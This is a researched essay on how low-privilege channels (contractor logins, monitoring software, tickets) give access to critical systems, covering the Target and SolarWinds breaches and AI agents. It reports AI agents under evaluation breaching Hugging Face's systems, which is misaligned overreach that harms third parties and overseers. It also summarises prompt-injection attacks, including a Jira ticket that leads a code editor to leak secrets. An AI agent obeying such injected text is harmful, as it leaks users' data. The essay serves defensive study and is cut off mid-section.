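# Low-privilege channels as routes to critical systems: security cases and their lessons for overseeing AI agents

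## Privilege, escalation and low-scrutiny channels

Much of computer security consists of deciding who may do what on a machine and making the machine enforce the decision. Organisations put most of the effort into critical systems, whose misuse would do serious harm, such as payment terminals, administrator accounts and the production servers that run a live service. They also use a much larger number of routine services, such as contractor portals, support tickets, shared calendars, monitoring software and package downloads (ready-made code that programmers fetch from public collections). These services are low-privilege channels, meaning that many people can use them, they carry few formal permissions, and hardly anyone watches them.

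Intruders have repeatedly used low-privilege channels to reach critical systems. The 2013 breach of the American retailer Target, for example, began with a contractor's login and ended at the payment terminals. AI agents, meaning AI models that use tools to take actions such as running programs or changing records, now use many of the same channels. They read tickets and calendars, and often work with the logins of the people they serve. Most of the terms used to describe this kind of access still apply, though they predate AI agents by half a century.

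### Accounts, permissions and credentials

A computer that serves many people tells them apart by giving each one an account with its own permissions. One account may read the payroll file, for example, while another may also change it. Privilege is what an account, program or agent may read, change or run. To use an account, a person or program presents a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity to the system. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that security engineers still cite, distinguishes authentication (verifying who is making a request) from authorisation (granting that party access to something). A credential only authenticates, so anyone who presents a stolen password gets all the privileges of the account's owner.

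Their example is an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the list of everyone on certain flights. The airline might withhold that list from the reservation desk so that police requests for it go to a manager of the right rank. The airline has the most reason to withhold this permission, even though printing a list looks like clerical work.

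Privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the system's owner did not grant, as when a hotel guest talks the front desk into a card that opens every room on the floor. Lateral movement means going from one machine or account to others inside a network, as when the guest walks through unlocked connecting doors from one room to the next. Intruders often combine the two. They use a weak account to reach a machine where somebody left a stronger credential, then use that credential to get into more machines.

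A list of permissions is a poor guide to what an account holder can bring about. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate the difficulty by asking whether there is any way somebody named O'Hara could get at file X. To answer, one must check whether O'Hara has permission to use the file, whether O'Hara can change who has permission, whether O'Hara can change who may change that, and so on. The full answer describes O'Hara's reach. The reach of an account or service is everything it can affect, directly or through other accounts and services. Unlike privilege, which can be read from a list, reach has to be worked out, and it can change whenever somebody elsewhere in the organisation alters a setting.

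A service that can bring a critical system down has reach over it, even if it can do nothing else. Saltzer and Schroeder count unauthorised denial of use as a security violation, alongside unauthorised reading and changing of information. Their examples of denial range from crashing a system to firing a bullet into the computer.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

Nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. *Security Design Principles* (2012) traces them to five principles that Saltzer published a year before the eight. Those five came from work on Multics, an early multi-user system whose builders put real effort into security.

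Least privilege, the best known of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, means giving each account or program only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer and Schroeder add that it also makes misuse of a privilege easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that privilege and need to be audited.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. To do this, the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It can reuse the result of an earlier check only if it updates stored results whenever permissions change. The checks must also work during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so they must cover the update services, backup jobs and monitoring programs that most users never see.

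Another of the eight principles, "least common mechanism", applies directly to routine services. It advises designers to minimise the machinery that all users share and depend on, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. Ticket queues and calendars are shared mechanisms almost by definition, and no organisation is going to give them up. Violating the principle can therefore only be a sign of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, which is how Saltzer and Schroeder meant all eight principles to be used.

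### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a loss of data at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, about eleven years before the paper was published. The system checked the permissions and found them in order, but it was still wrong to allow what followed. Hardy calls the story "nearly true".

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can execute. A customer could also name a file for the compiler to write debugging notes to. Separately, staff had set the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It saved these to a file in a system directory, so staff gave it a licence to write to files throughout that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

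A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging notes. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging notes replaced the billing records.

The customer had no authority over the billing file. The compiler had it, and used it at the customer's request. That is a confused deputy: a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. (Recent access rules for AI agents, such as the SEAGENT system, turn the idea into a formal condition.)

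Hardy has trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote notes wherever the customer asked was correct when it was written. It became wrong when staff added the licence, and to notice this they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. The obvious patches also have problems. If the compiler refused to write to any file in the system directory, it would turn away customers with a legitimate reason to write there. If it refused only the billing file, other sensitive files would stay exposed, and somebody would have to revise the compiler whenever a new one was added. By the last time Hardy wrote down the rule for opening a file, it needed fourteen "ands" and "ors".

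This case suggests that both older principles, complete mediation and least privilege, are incomplete. The operating system did check the access, as complete mediation requires, but it checked whether the compiler could write to the file rather than whose authority the compiler was using. Least privilege would have helped more. The compiler needed only one file but held a licence for a directory, so a narrower licence would have saved the billing records. But Hardy adds that the statistics file needs protection too. The compiler must be able to write to that file, so even with the narrowest workable licence, a customer who gave the file's name could still have wrecked it.

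Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer who ran it, and could not mark which one a request relied on. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as unforgeable tickets proving that the holder may use a particular object. The compiler would keep a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would give it a ticket for the output file instead of just a name. A customer without a ticket for the billing file would therefore have none to give the compiler. Hardy reports that systems designed this way were usually smaller than conventional ones and ran very well, though he was the senior architect of a company that had built one.

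### Why routine services get little scrutiny

Organisations ration attention by how sensitive a service looks, so they may not see a compiler's debugging option as a threat to the accounts department. Some rationing is unavoidable, because a security analyst who had to review every calendar invitation would soon become careless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by independent experts with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, notes that human review of AI systems matters most where a wrong decision can do significant harm, as in finance or healthcare. It adds that review is often impractical because decisions come too quickly, and that reviewers tend to trust the machine more than they should.

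The company judges how sensitive a service is mostly by what it contains and what its own account may do, but the harm a service can do depends on what it can reach. Apparent sensitivity and potential harm often match, which is why the practice persists.

Excess access is also hard to notice. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that errors which leave an unwanted path open do not show up in normal use, because normal users do not try improper paths. Users complain when a mistake locks them out of a file they need, but a mistake that lets somebody in may go unnoticed. They use this to argue that systems should start from no access and add permissions one by one. It also explains how an unremarkable service can hold far too much access for years without anyone checking.

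### Where reach comes from

A service with few permissions of its own can gain reach in three ways.

A low-privilege channel may hold credentials for critical systems. A backup program that copies a company's databases every night has to log in to each of them, so whoever controls the program can use those logins. The sensible defence is to store fewer credentials, limit what each one can access and replace them often.

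A low-privilege device may be connected to a critical system. An office printer may hold no credentials and still share a network with the payroll server, so a person who controls the printer can send the server traffic that no outsider could. It helps to segment the network so that access to one part does not give access to another.

A more powerful party may also act on what a low-privilege service carries. A web form for changing a supplier's bank details has no access to money, but the finance clerk who reads it does. Hardy's compiler is a similar case, since the customer supplied a file name and the compiler used its own licence to write to that file. The clerk, or a program doing the clerk's job, has to handle incoming requests differently, because the web form has no permissions to remove.

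Bengio and colleagues similarly distinguish between three risk factors in AI deployment settings: the criticality of the systems an AI deals with, its access (the channels through which it can affect the world) and its permissions (the specific actions it is authorised to take). An inventory of permissions alone would miss channels such as the printer and the web form.

Reach through content is the hardest kind to find in any inventory, and AI agents have made it a much larger problem. An agent receives both its instructions and its working material as text. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the failure to keep the two apart "instruction boundary collapse". Prompt injection exploits this failure by placing text in material that an AI system reads, so that the system treats the text as an instruction. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*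 (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that a blanket ban on following such text would not work, because agents have to let some of what they read change what they do. For example, an agent learns to use a tool from the tool's documentation.

Christodorescu and colleagues examined eleven attacks on real agent products. One began with a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking work, and ended with an AI code editor leaking secrets from a software project and personal files such as cloud credentials. The attack required the developer to have relaxed or switched off the step in which a person confirms the editor's actions. All eleven cases involved a violation of secure information flow, meaning roughly that instructions from an unknown source, or confidential data, reached places they should not have. Six also involved a violation of least privilege. Narrower permissions would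 therefore have helped in about half the cases, as Hardy's parenthesis would lead one to expect, though eleven hand-picked cases prove little about frequencies.

### How an AI agent gets its permissions

Someone has to give an agent access to an account before it can act on a company's systems. The account may be the agent's own, its user's, or one that several parties share.

Giving an agent its own account treats it like a new employee. An administrator can keep its permissions narrow, and the logs name the agent. It is then what Saltzer and Schroeder call a "principal", the entity that receives permissions and the unit of accountability. The drawback is that somebody must decide in advance what the agent will need, and an agent for general errands needs some access to many systems. If many employees can give it tasks, it is also in the position of Hardy's compiler, a program with many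 permissions that acts on requests from people with few.

An agent that uses the user's account works in a session where the user has already logged in, so by default it can do whatever the user can. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks a browser agent to comment on an issue in GitLab, a site where programmers keep code and discuss bugs, to say that the work is done. Least privilege would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asked for a summary of the same issue, the agent would need to read it but would no longer need to write.

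An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can state the permissions once and others can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, and nobody knows the task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues want software that predicts the right permissions from each request, which they treat as an open research problem. This is hard partly because the agent may already have read text from a stranger by the second request. Wiping what it has read is safe but makes it less useful. Complete mediation, which means checking every action against the rules, is also difficult because a browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and these don't show what an action will do. One design they discuss checks the messages sent from the browser to the website, where the effect of a click is visible.

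A shared account is convenient but weakens accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a "protection group" in 1975, meaning a principal that several individuals may use. The account needs enough permissions for its most demanding user, so everyone else gets them too. Unless some other record exists, the log records only that the group acted, not which person or agent it was.

An agent may work for hours unobserved, whichever account it uses. The field of AI control, which Bengio and colleagues call nascent, studies measures meant to keep an AI system from doing serious harm even if its operators do not trust its aims. People cannot review everything an agent does, so they concentrate on actions that look high-stakes, which leaves open what an agent could do through actions that look routine. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems posed no immediate risk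 of loss of control. By September, after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was more pessimistic in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It worried most that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. The immediate lesson it drew was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices.

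## Facilities: the Target breach of 2013

In November and December 2013, intruders copied the details of about 40 million credit and debit cards from the checkout terminals of Target, one of the largest retailers in the United States. They also took names, postal addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from up to 70 million customer records. They reportedly got into Target's network with a login that a small refrigeration contractor in Pennsylvania used for paperwork.

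The most useful account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's majority staff wrote it for a hearing on 26 March 2014, where Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, testified. Target had not finished its forensic investigation, so the staff relied on press reports and published expert analyses. Many of these used unnamed sources, and some details remain unconfirmed.

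### A login for paperwork

The contractor, Fazio Mechanical Services, could connect remotely to Target's systems for electronic billing, contract submission and project management. In many retellings, the intruders instead came in through the heating or refrigeration controls, a version that probably grew out of early guesses about Fazio's access. When the journalist Brian Krebs named Fazio on 5 February (KrebsOnSecurity, 2014), nobody had explained why a refrigeration firm needed a login. A security expert at a large retailer told Krebs that chains commonly monitor store temperatures and let vendors maintain the software remotely. A university expert made a similar guess in MPR News' *Target hackers breached account security via Penn. heating contractor*.

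On 6 February 2014, Fazio said it did no remote monitoring or control of heating, cooling or refrigeration for Target. A day later, *Target Breach Underscores Need to Monitor Third-Party Network Access* (Lemos, 2014) still described a compromised heating system as the "launch pad" for the attack.

A company that believed the intruders got in through Target's heating controls might move its own thermostats to a separate network and do nothing about contractor logins. A former Target employee told KrebsOnSecurity (2014) that nearly all of Target's contractors used the same external billing system. If so, a stolen login from almost any of them might have worked. Krebs thinks the intruders probably sent malicious emails widely, rather than singling out a refrigeration firm, and only later noticed that one of their victims worked for Target.

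Target ranked its vendors by risk. Mulligan explains in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Protecting Personal Consumer Information from Cyber Attacks and Data Breaches* (2015), that the company evaluated high-risk vendors periodically, medium-risk vendors less often and low-risk vendors not at all. A former manager of Target's vendors told KrebsOnSecurity that only vendors with direct access to confidential information received a login token, and that Target "would have paid very little attention to vendors like Fazio". Target was ranking vendors by privilege, which works only if a low-ranked vendor's login can reach the billing system and nothing else.

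### From the contractor's inbox to the checkout

The intruders began with Fazio. According to Krebs's sources, they used an email carrying malicious software to steal the firm's login at least two months before they started stealing card data. Investigators told Krebs that Fazio relied mainly on the free version of a malware scanner, which did not detect threats in real time and was not licensed for use by companies. Fazio said its security fully complied with industry practice.

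Shortly before the breach, the assessor Trustwave certified that Target met the card industry's data security standard. Target gives the date as 20 September 2013 in *Written Questions for the Record of Chairman Leahy* (Mulligan, 2014).

The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November, according to Mulligan's *Written Testimony* (2014), though Krebs's sources said 15 November. By 28 November they had put card-stealing software on a small number of terminals, apparently as a test, and by 30 November they had it on most of them. The software copied the data from a card's magnetic stripe before Target's system encrypted it. On 30 November they also installed a second kind of program on a Target server to send the data out, which they updated twice around midnight on the night of 2–3 December. They began moving data out on 2 December and collected 11 gigabytes over the next two weeks. They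 moved it between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in the traffic of busy shopping hours.

Target found out about the breach from the Justice Department, which called on the evening of 12 December. The company confirmed the intrusion on 15 December and removed the malware from nearly all its registers that day, but missed 25 machines that were offline at the time. The Washington Times (2014) reported from an earlier hearing that these machines went on losing data for three more days, affecting fewer than 150 additional customers. This is why some accounts date the end of the breach to 15 December and others to 18 December. Target told the public about the stolen card data on 19 December, a day after Krebs broke the story, and about the customer records on 10 January.

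Mulligan testified that at least 12 million customers were in both groups, so the breach affected at most 98 million people. The often-cited total of 110 million adds the two figures and counts those customers twice.

### The missing middle

The public record does not show how the intruders got from the contractor's access to the payment terminals, as the committee's staff say more than once. When the committee's chairman, Jay Rockefeller, pressed Mulligan on Target's monitoring of its network, Mulligan called the intruders' route "an excellent question" and had no answer. In his written testimony, he adds only that they moved through the system with "higher-level credentials". This means they escalated their privileges, but he does not say where they found the stronger logins.

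A former member of Target's security team speculated to Krebs that the server behind the billing portal was connected to the rest of the corporate network, because Target's administrators logged in to it from inside. The staff also relay a suggestion that the intruders used an account built into a piece of management software, but note that nobody has explained how the intruders would have learned the password. An investigation by the states later confirmed how the intrusion began. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Conn. Leads $18.5M Settlement with Target Corporation over 2013 Data Breach* (2017), the intruders used a vendor's stolen credentials to get into a gateway server on or about 12 November.

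### The kill chain

The staff organised their analysis around the "kill chain", a framework that security researchers at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into seven phases. The intruder studies possible victims (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious file (weaponisation) and gets it to the victim (delivery). The file's code uses a flaw to run (exploitation), sets up lasting access (installation) and lets the intruder direct it from outside (command and control). The intruder then carries out their goal, such as taking data out (actions on objectives).

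The Lockheed Martin researchers wanted defenders to stop relying on fixed barriers and to study each attempted intrusion for clues to the next. Their central argument is that a defender can stop an intrusion at any phase, because the intruder has to complete all seven. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of stopping an intruder at each phase. If the chances are independent, the intruder gets through all seven only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), so the combined defences would stop about 79% of intrusions.

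The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that defences fail independently. A single mistaken belief about a network can cause several to fail at once, and something like that seems to have happened at Target.

The framework also fits this case a little awkwardly. The emails that count as "delivery" went to Fazio, while most of the later phases took place at Target, and none of the seven phases is lateral movement. The staff discuss the move from the billing system to the inner network under "installation" and acknowledge that the route is unclear, a gap that a seven-phase chart can hide.

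Still, the exercise shows specific things Target could have done differently. Some are minor, such as publishing less information about its vendor systems. Target could also have allowed only approved programs to run on its registers, or let its servers send files only to approved destinations. The contractor logins, the network segmentation and the automated warnings are the missed opportunities that deserve a closer look.

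### A second factor, and why contractors did without

Target rarely asked low-level contractors for a second factor, which is something a user must supply besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Requiring one would have made Fazio's stolen password much less useful, though it would have caused some inconvenience for every firm that invoiced Target.

The card industry's standard required a second factor for remote access to payment networks, but the billing system was not part of one. Avivah Litan, a fraud analyst at the research firm Gartner, told KrebsOnSecurity that Target would not have needed a second factor for every vendor if it believed its network was properly segmented. On that reading, the contractors' weak logins were acceptable because segmentation was supposed to keep them away from the payment network.

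### Segmentation

A company segments a network by putting firewalls between its parts and listing the traffic that may cross. Target's billing system had to receive invoices and pass them to the staff who paid them. It had no reason to contact a cash register, so a firewall could have blocked any connection between the two.

Registers need software updates, and the same administrators may look after registers and office servers, so some access has to cross the firewall between them. If an administrator's login works on both sides, an intruder who steals it can cross too. Litan raised this possibility for Target, and Krebs's source on the security team said that almost all the company's internal applications took logins from one central directory. Segmentation therefore has to separate accounts as well as networks.

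The best evidence on Target's segmentation is a leaked confidential report obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015). It was written by Verizon consultants whom Target hired within days of the breach to probe its network. Between 21 December 2013 and 1 March 2014, the consultants found "no controls limiting their access to any system", including the registers. In one test, they took over a deli scale in one store and used it to communicate with cash registers in another. Within a week, they also cracked 86% of the roughly 547,000 passwords they had collected.

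A deli scale in one store could reach the checkouts in another, even though it had about as few permissions as a networked device can have.

Target would neither confirm nor deny that the document was genuine. Even if it was, it shows only what skilled people could do from inside the network just after the breach, and the intruders may have taken another route. But it is hard to reconcile with what Mulligan told the committee more than three weeks after the consultants finished. He said he understood Target to have had "proper segmentation in place" and cited the September certificate as support.

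### What the certificate covered

The card companies require merchants to meet the standard before processing card payments, and Visa wants an independent assessor to check large merchants once a year. Target had satisfied about 300 requirements. In its annual filing, which the Senate Commerce Committee's staff quote, the company specified that the assessor had approved "the portion of our network that handles payment card information".

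The billing system lay outside that portion. Litan also pointed out that the standard did not require companies to keep payment and other operations on separate networks. A company could choose to separate them and then treat the other systems as outside the payment rules. This is sensible if the separation holds, but if it fails, anyone can approach the certified payment network through an uncertified billing portal.

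None of this proves that Trustwave did its work badly. An assessor can check the payment systems carefully and still leave a company exposed through a system outside the payment rules. Mulligan said the assessment covered segmentation, and it may well have. If the Verizon report is accurate, either the assessor missed how open the network was or the network changed soon afterwards.

### Did the ignored alarms matter more?

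Target's monitoring tools detected the intruders. Most of what the public knows about this comes from a *Bloomberg Businessweek* investigation, which MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014) and Minneapolis's *Star Tribune* summarised. Around 28 November an antivirus program flagged a server. On 30 November a $1.6 million detection tool that Target had bought from the security company FireEye raised alerts about unfamiliar software on the same server, and Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed them to the security team in Minneapolis. More alerts followed when the intruders updated the software. The FireEye tool also identified the addresses of the machines to which the intruders planned to send the data.

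The tool could also have deleted the software without asking anyone, but Target's team had turned that function off. The security chief of the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace, which used the same product, said this was not unusual, since security teams like to make the final decision themselves. Target's team did make one. In a statement that Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes, the company said its staff had evaluated the activity and judged that it "did not warrant immediate follow up". The alert carried a generic name, and the team was assessing hundreds of alerts a day. (OpenAI would discount an alert of its own in June 2026.)

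The security writer Bruce Schneier concluded that the response was the real failure. Schneier (2014), in *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach*, endorses the *Businessweek* finding that the first alarms came before any card data had left the network, so a prompt response would have prevented the theft. Schneier acknowledges that he had a product to sell, since his new company helped businesses respond to incidents, but the dates support him. The first FireEye alerts came on 30 November, and the data began to leave on 2 December.

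That gave Target about two days. Deleting the flagged program would probably not have been enough, because the intruders were still inside and could install another copy. Most of the registers were already collecting cards by then. To end the theft, the security team would have had to treat the alert as a sign of a larger intrusion, trace it to the registers and clean them. When Target finally did this, it took three days from the Justice Department's call, with outside experts and a strong hint about where to look. Two days might have been enough to cut off the outgoing traffic, which was the most urgent step. The case that a quick response would have helped is weaker for the 70 million customer records, since public reports do not establish how the intruders reached them.

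Schneier is probably right that the alarms were Target's last good chance to protect the card data, but that doesn't mean the contractor's access mattered less. The alarms depended on a person correctly interpreting an ambiguous message during the busiest shopping week of the year. A firewall between the billing system and the registers would have worked even if Target's staff weren't paying attention.

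A second factor on Fazio's login would have blocked only one way in. Verizon's consultants failed to break in from the internet in February 2014, but Target had spent two months tightening its defences by then, so their failure is weak evidence that a stolen login was the only practical way in the previous November. If attackers could reach the checkouts from a deli scale, almost any foothold in the network would have been enough. Of the three missed opportunities, weak segmentation looks like the most serious, because it let a minor theft from a contractor threaten every store.

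### Lawsuits and repairs

The banks that had issued the stolen cards sued Target over the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraud, and they emphasized the disabled function in court. Proskauer (2014), a law firm, reported that December that Judge Paul Magnuson had let most of their case go ahead. He held that Target owed the banks a duty to protect customer data, relying on their allegation that the company had deliberately switched off a feature that would have prevented the harm. A judge assumes at that stage that the allegations are true, so he did not find that Target had done this. In September 2015 he allowed the banks to sue as a class. By then, according to Legal Newsline, customers had settled their own action, subject to the court's final approval.

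In May 2017 Target agreed to pay $18.5 million to 47 states and the District of Columbia, at the time the largest multistate settlement over a data breach. Other costs were much larger. Target had recorded $61 million in breach expenses for the last quarter of 2013 alone, and at the March 2014 hearing Senator Claire McCaskill put the cost to banks and credit unions at about $200 million. She complained that a company has less reason to protect data when somebody else pays for the loss. Visa's representative replied that the card networks could shift part of the cost to a merchant found to have broken the industry's rules.

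Target's repairs followed the staff's list fairly closely. The company closed the portal the intruders had entered through, reduced the number of people with access to its systems and required two-factor authentication more widely. It strengthened the firewalls between parts of its network and sped up installing software that lets registers run only approved programs. Responsibility for data security had been divided among teams that reported to several executives. Target later brought in new leaders and built a central monitoring centre, and by 2015 it had a red team, a group authorised to attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses before intruders do.

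Target also brought forward a $100 million move to chip cards, which send a code that works for only one transaction. The chips make the data at a register much less useful for fraud, though they don't keep intruders out. Target's Canadian stores already took chip cards, as Canada required, and the breach did not affect them. In written answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, Mulligan said the intruders' software could not have captured the same information from a chip transaction.

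## Telemetry: SolarWinds in 2020 and an OpenAI outage in 2024

Target's monitoring tools detected the intruders in 2013, but the company's staff did not follow up. Monitoring software can also let intruders in or cause an outage. It only collects telemetry, the measurements that systems send automatically so that their operators can monitor them, but an operator who wants to watch a whole network has to install the software, or give it access, almost everywhere. Russian intelligence exploited this wide access in 2020 to get into American government networks through a monitoring product called Orion. In December 2024 engineers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, switched on a new telemetry service and lost most of the company's systems for an afternoon, with no intruder involved.

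### What Orion could reach

Orion is a suite of programs from SolarWinds that IT departments use to monitor their networks. To find out whether a router is overloaded or a server is running out of disk space, a monitoring program has to query the device, and a well-configured device answers only if the program presents a login or a shared secret. A program that monitors 5,000 devices therefore needs credentials for each one, or a few that work on all of them. Federal agencies also used Orion to manage network devices, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022). Some of the credentials therefore had to let Orion change settings as well as read them.

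Least privilege does not rule this out, because monitoring a network requires broad access. An administrator could trim Orion's permissions slightly, but a monitoring program that cannot reach most of the network isn't much use.

The government's instructions for removing Orion are the best public evidence of how far its access went. On 13 December 2020 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian federal networks, issued *Emergency Directive 21-01*. Agencies had to disconnect the affected versions immediately and confirm by noon the next day that they had done so. After removing any accounts the intruders had set up, they had to treat every machine that Orion monitored as compromised, rebuild those machines from trusted copies, and reset every credential that Orion used or stored. CISA's later guidance gave a good practical definition of reach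 by counting as one "network" all the machines that shared any account credentials or a relationship of trust with Orion.

Agencies that obeyed lost a tool for monitoring their networks in the same week they needed to search them for intruders. In January 2021, CISA told agencies that were considering using Orion again to weigh the risks against the visibility it gave them.

### A tampered update

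The intruders were inside SolarWinds long before they reached its customers. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) dated the start of the campaign to September 2019, but GAO's 2022 report put the first breach in January 2019, citing the company's chief executive. SolarWinds never established how the intruders got in. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published by SolarWinds, describes evidence that they used stolen credentials and had access to the company's email and software development systems for at least nine months before their first attempt on Orion.

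Software companies use an automated process called a build to turn programmers' code into a finished product. The intruders altered Orion during the build, so reviewing the programmers' code would not have revealed the change. They tried this with test code in October 2019. In February 2020 they began inserting a backdoor, a hidden program that gives an outsider remote access, and SolarWinds unknowingly included it in the versions it released between March and June. Customers then installed these versions as routine updates from a supplier they trusted.

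FireEye, the security company whose detection tool had raised the alerts at Target, discovered an intrusion into its own systems in November 2020. It later told SolarWinds that someone had tampered with Orion. By November, the first altered version had been out for about eight months. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

On 14 December 2020, SolarWinds told the securities regulator that about 33,000 of its more than 300,000 customers used Orion and that fewer than 18,000 might have installed a tampered version (Krebs on Security, 2020). By May 2021, SolarWinds said the intruders had broken into fewer than 100 organisations, about half of one per cent of the 18,000 that many news reports had given.

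SolarWinds explained that the 18,000 were customers who had downloaded an affected version. Some never installed it, and others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders and so did nothing. For the rest, SolarWinds examined a sample of records showing which internet addresses the servers had looked up. It concluded that only a very small proportion had exchanged traffic with the server from which the intruders ran their operations.

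SolarWinds says that estimates from the government and outside researchers agree with its own, though the company has good reason to prefer a low figure and a sample of lookup records can miss cases. The figure also fits an espionage operation, because spies who entered all 18,000 networks would presumably have been caught much sooner by a company like FireEye. The update mainly gave them a long list of networks to choose from, and GAO says they chose a smaller group of high-value targets, including the federal government.

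The most instructive cases are the customers whose servers had no internet access, because they had installed the backdoor and were still protected. A monitoring server needs to connect to the devices it monitors, but rarely to unknown machines. CISA later required federal agencies that wanted to run Orion to block its traffic to and from the public internet. Agencies also had to give Orion's service accounts the minimum privilege they needed "whenever possible" and keep on-premises copies from holding any cloud accounts. These measures would not have kept the tampered update out, but they would have limited what the backdoor could do.

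The attack also disrupted more agencies than the low count of victims suggests. An agency that had run an affected version had to investigate even if nobody had used the backdoor, and it had to change every credential Orion had ever used before it could rebuild the software. CISA warned that even the cleaned version carried some risk, since the intruders had probably learned enough about Orion's code to find other flaws in it. CISA also had evidence that the same group had entered some networks without using Orion, so an agency could not rule out an intrusion just because it had never installed the product.

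### The missing records

Intruders got into the networks of nine federal agencies. The House Oversight Committee's *Chairwoman Maloney Issues Statement on GAO Audit of Federal Agency Response* (2022) quotes the relevant passages of the GAO report. Six agencies told GAO that they could not generate and keep enough telemetry to work out what had happened on their networks. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none. GAO also warned that the intruders might still have undetected access.

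Even a more careful agency that kept 180 days of logs could see back only to the middle of June if it began looking on 13 December 2020, but SolarWinds had started shipping the backdoor in March. With 90 days of logs, it could see back only to September.

In 2021 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, ordered them to log much more and to reach an advanced level of logging by August 2023. GAO's *Federal Agencies Made Progress, but Need to Fully Implement Incident Response Requirements* (2023) found that 3 of 23 agencies had reached that level. Three more were at the basic level, and 17 were at the lowest, which OMB's scale labels "not effective". Agencies blamed staff shortages and technical problems, among other things.

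OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) rescinded the rule on 22 May 2026, with immediate effect, and told agencies to focus on monitoring their networks in real time and being able to investigate afterwards. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), OMB had concluded that most agencies could neither manage nor afford to keep so much data with no clear use. Agencies must now keep at least six months of searchable logs. CISA had 90 days to publish a technical design, and agencies then had another 90 to update their plans. Nick Leiserson, a former White House cyber official, complained in CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* (2026) that this gave agencies a reason to stop budgeting for logs for half a year or more.

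The complaint about cost is fair, since 17 agencies failed to meet even the basic level of the old rule. But six months of logs is about what the better-prepared agencies had in 2020, and it would not have covered the first three months of the SolarWinds operation. An agency can't know in advance which logs will have a clear use, and a patient intruder can outlast any fixed retention period. A sensible compromise might be to keep a few kinds of record for years, such as which outside addresses the monitoring servers contact, and delete the rest on schedule.

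### The case against the company

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) describes sweeping allegations of fraud and poor internal controls, based on what the company had said about its security before the breach and what it disclosed afterwards. In July 2024 the court dismissed most of the allegations but let a narrow set of fraud claims continue (Parker Poe, *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action*, 2025).

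The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had agreed on a settlement in principle, but on 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same claims again. SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion, and McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the filing does not explain what had changed since July. No court therefore ruled on whether the remaining statements were fraudulent. Even a verdict would not have settled how much access a monitoring product should have, because the case was about what SolarWinds told investors.

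### OpenAI, 11 December 2024

Unlike the 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, the December 2024 outage was not a security breach. Nearly everything the public knows about it comes from OpenAI's own write-up, *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, in which the company is unusually frank about its mistakes. All times below are Pacific Standard Time.

OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of clusters, which are groups of machines (nodes) that a program called Kubernetes manages together. The nodes that answer users' requests make up a cluster's data plane. The control plane manages the rest of the cluster by tracking what is running where and carrying out engineers' instructions. Programs and engineers contact it through machines called API servers.

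OpenAI wanted better measurements of its control planes as part of an effort to make its services more reliable. On 10 December its engineers installed a new telemetry service on a staging cluster, which is used for testing, and it worked as expected. They worried mainly that the service would use too much processing power or memory, so they checked both in every cluster before the release, but they didn't check how many requests it would send to the API servers.

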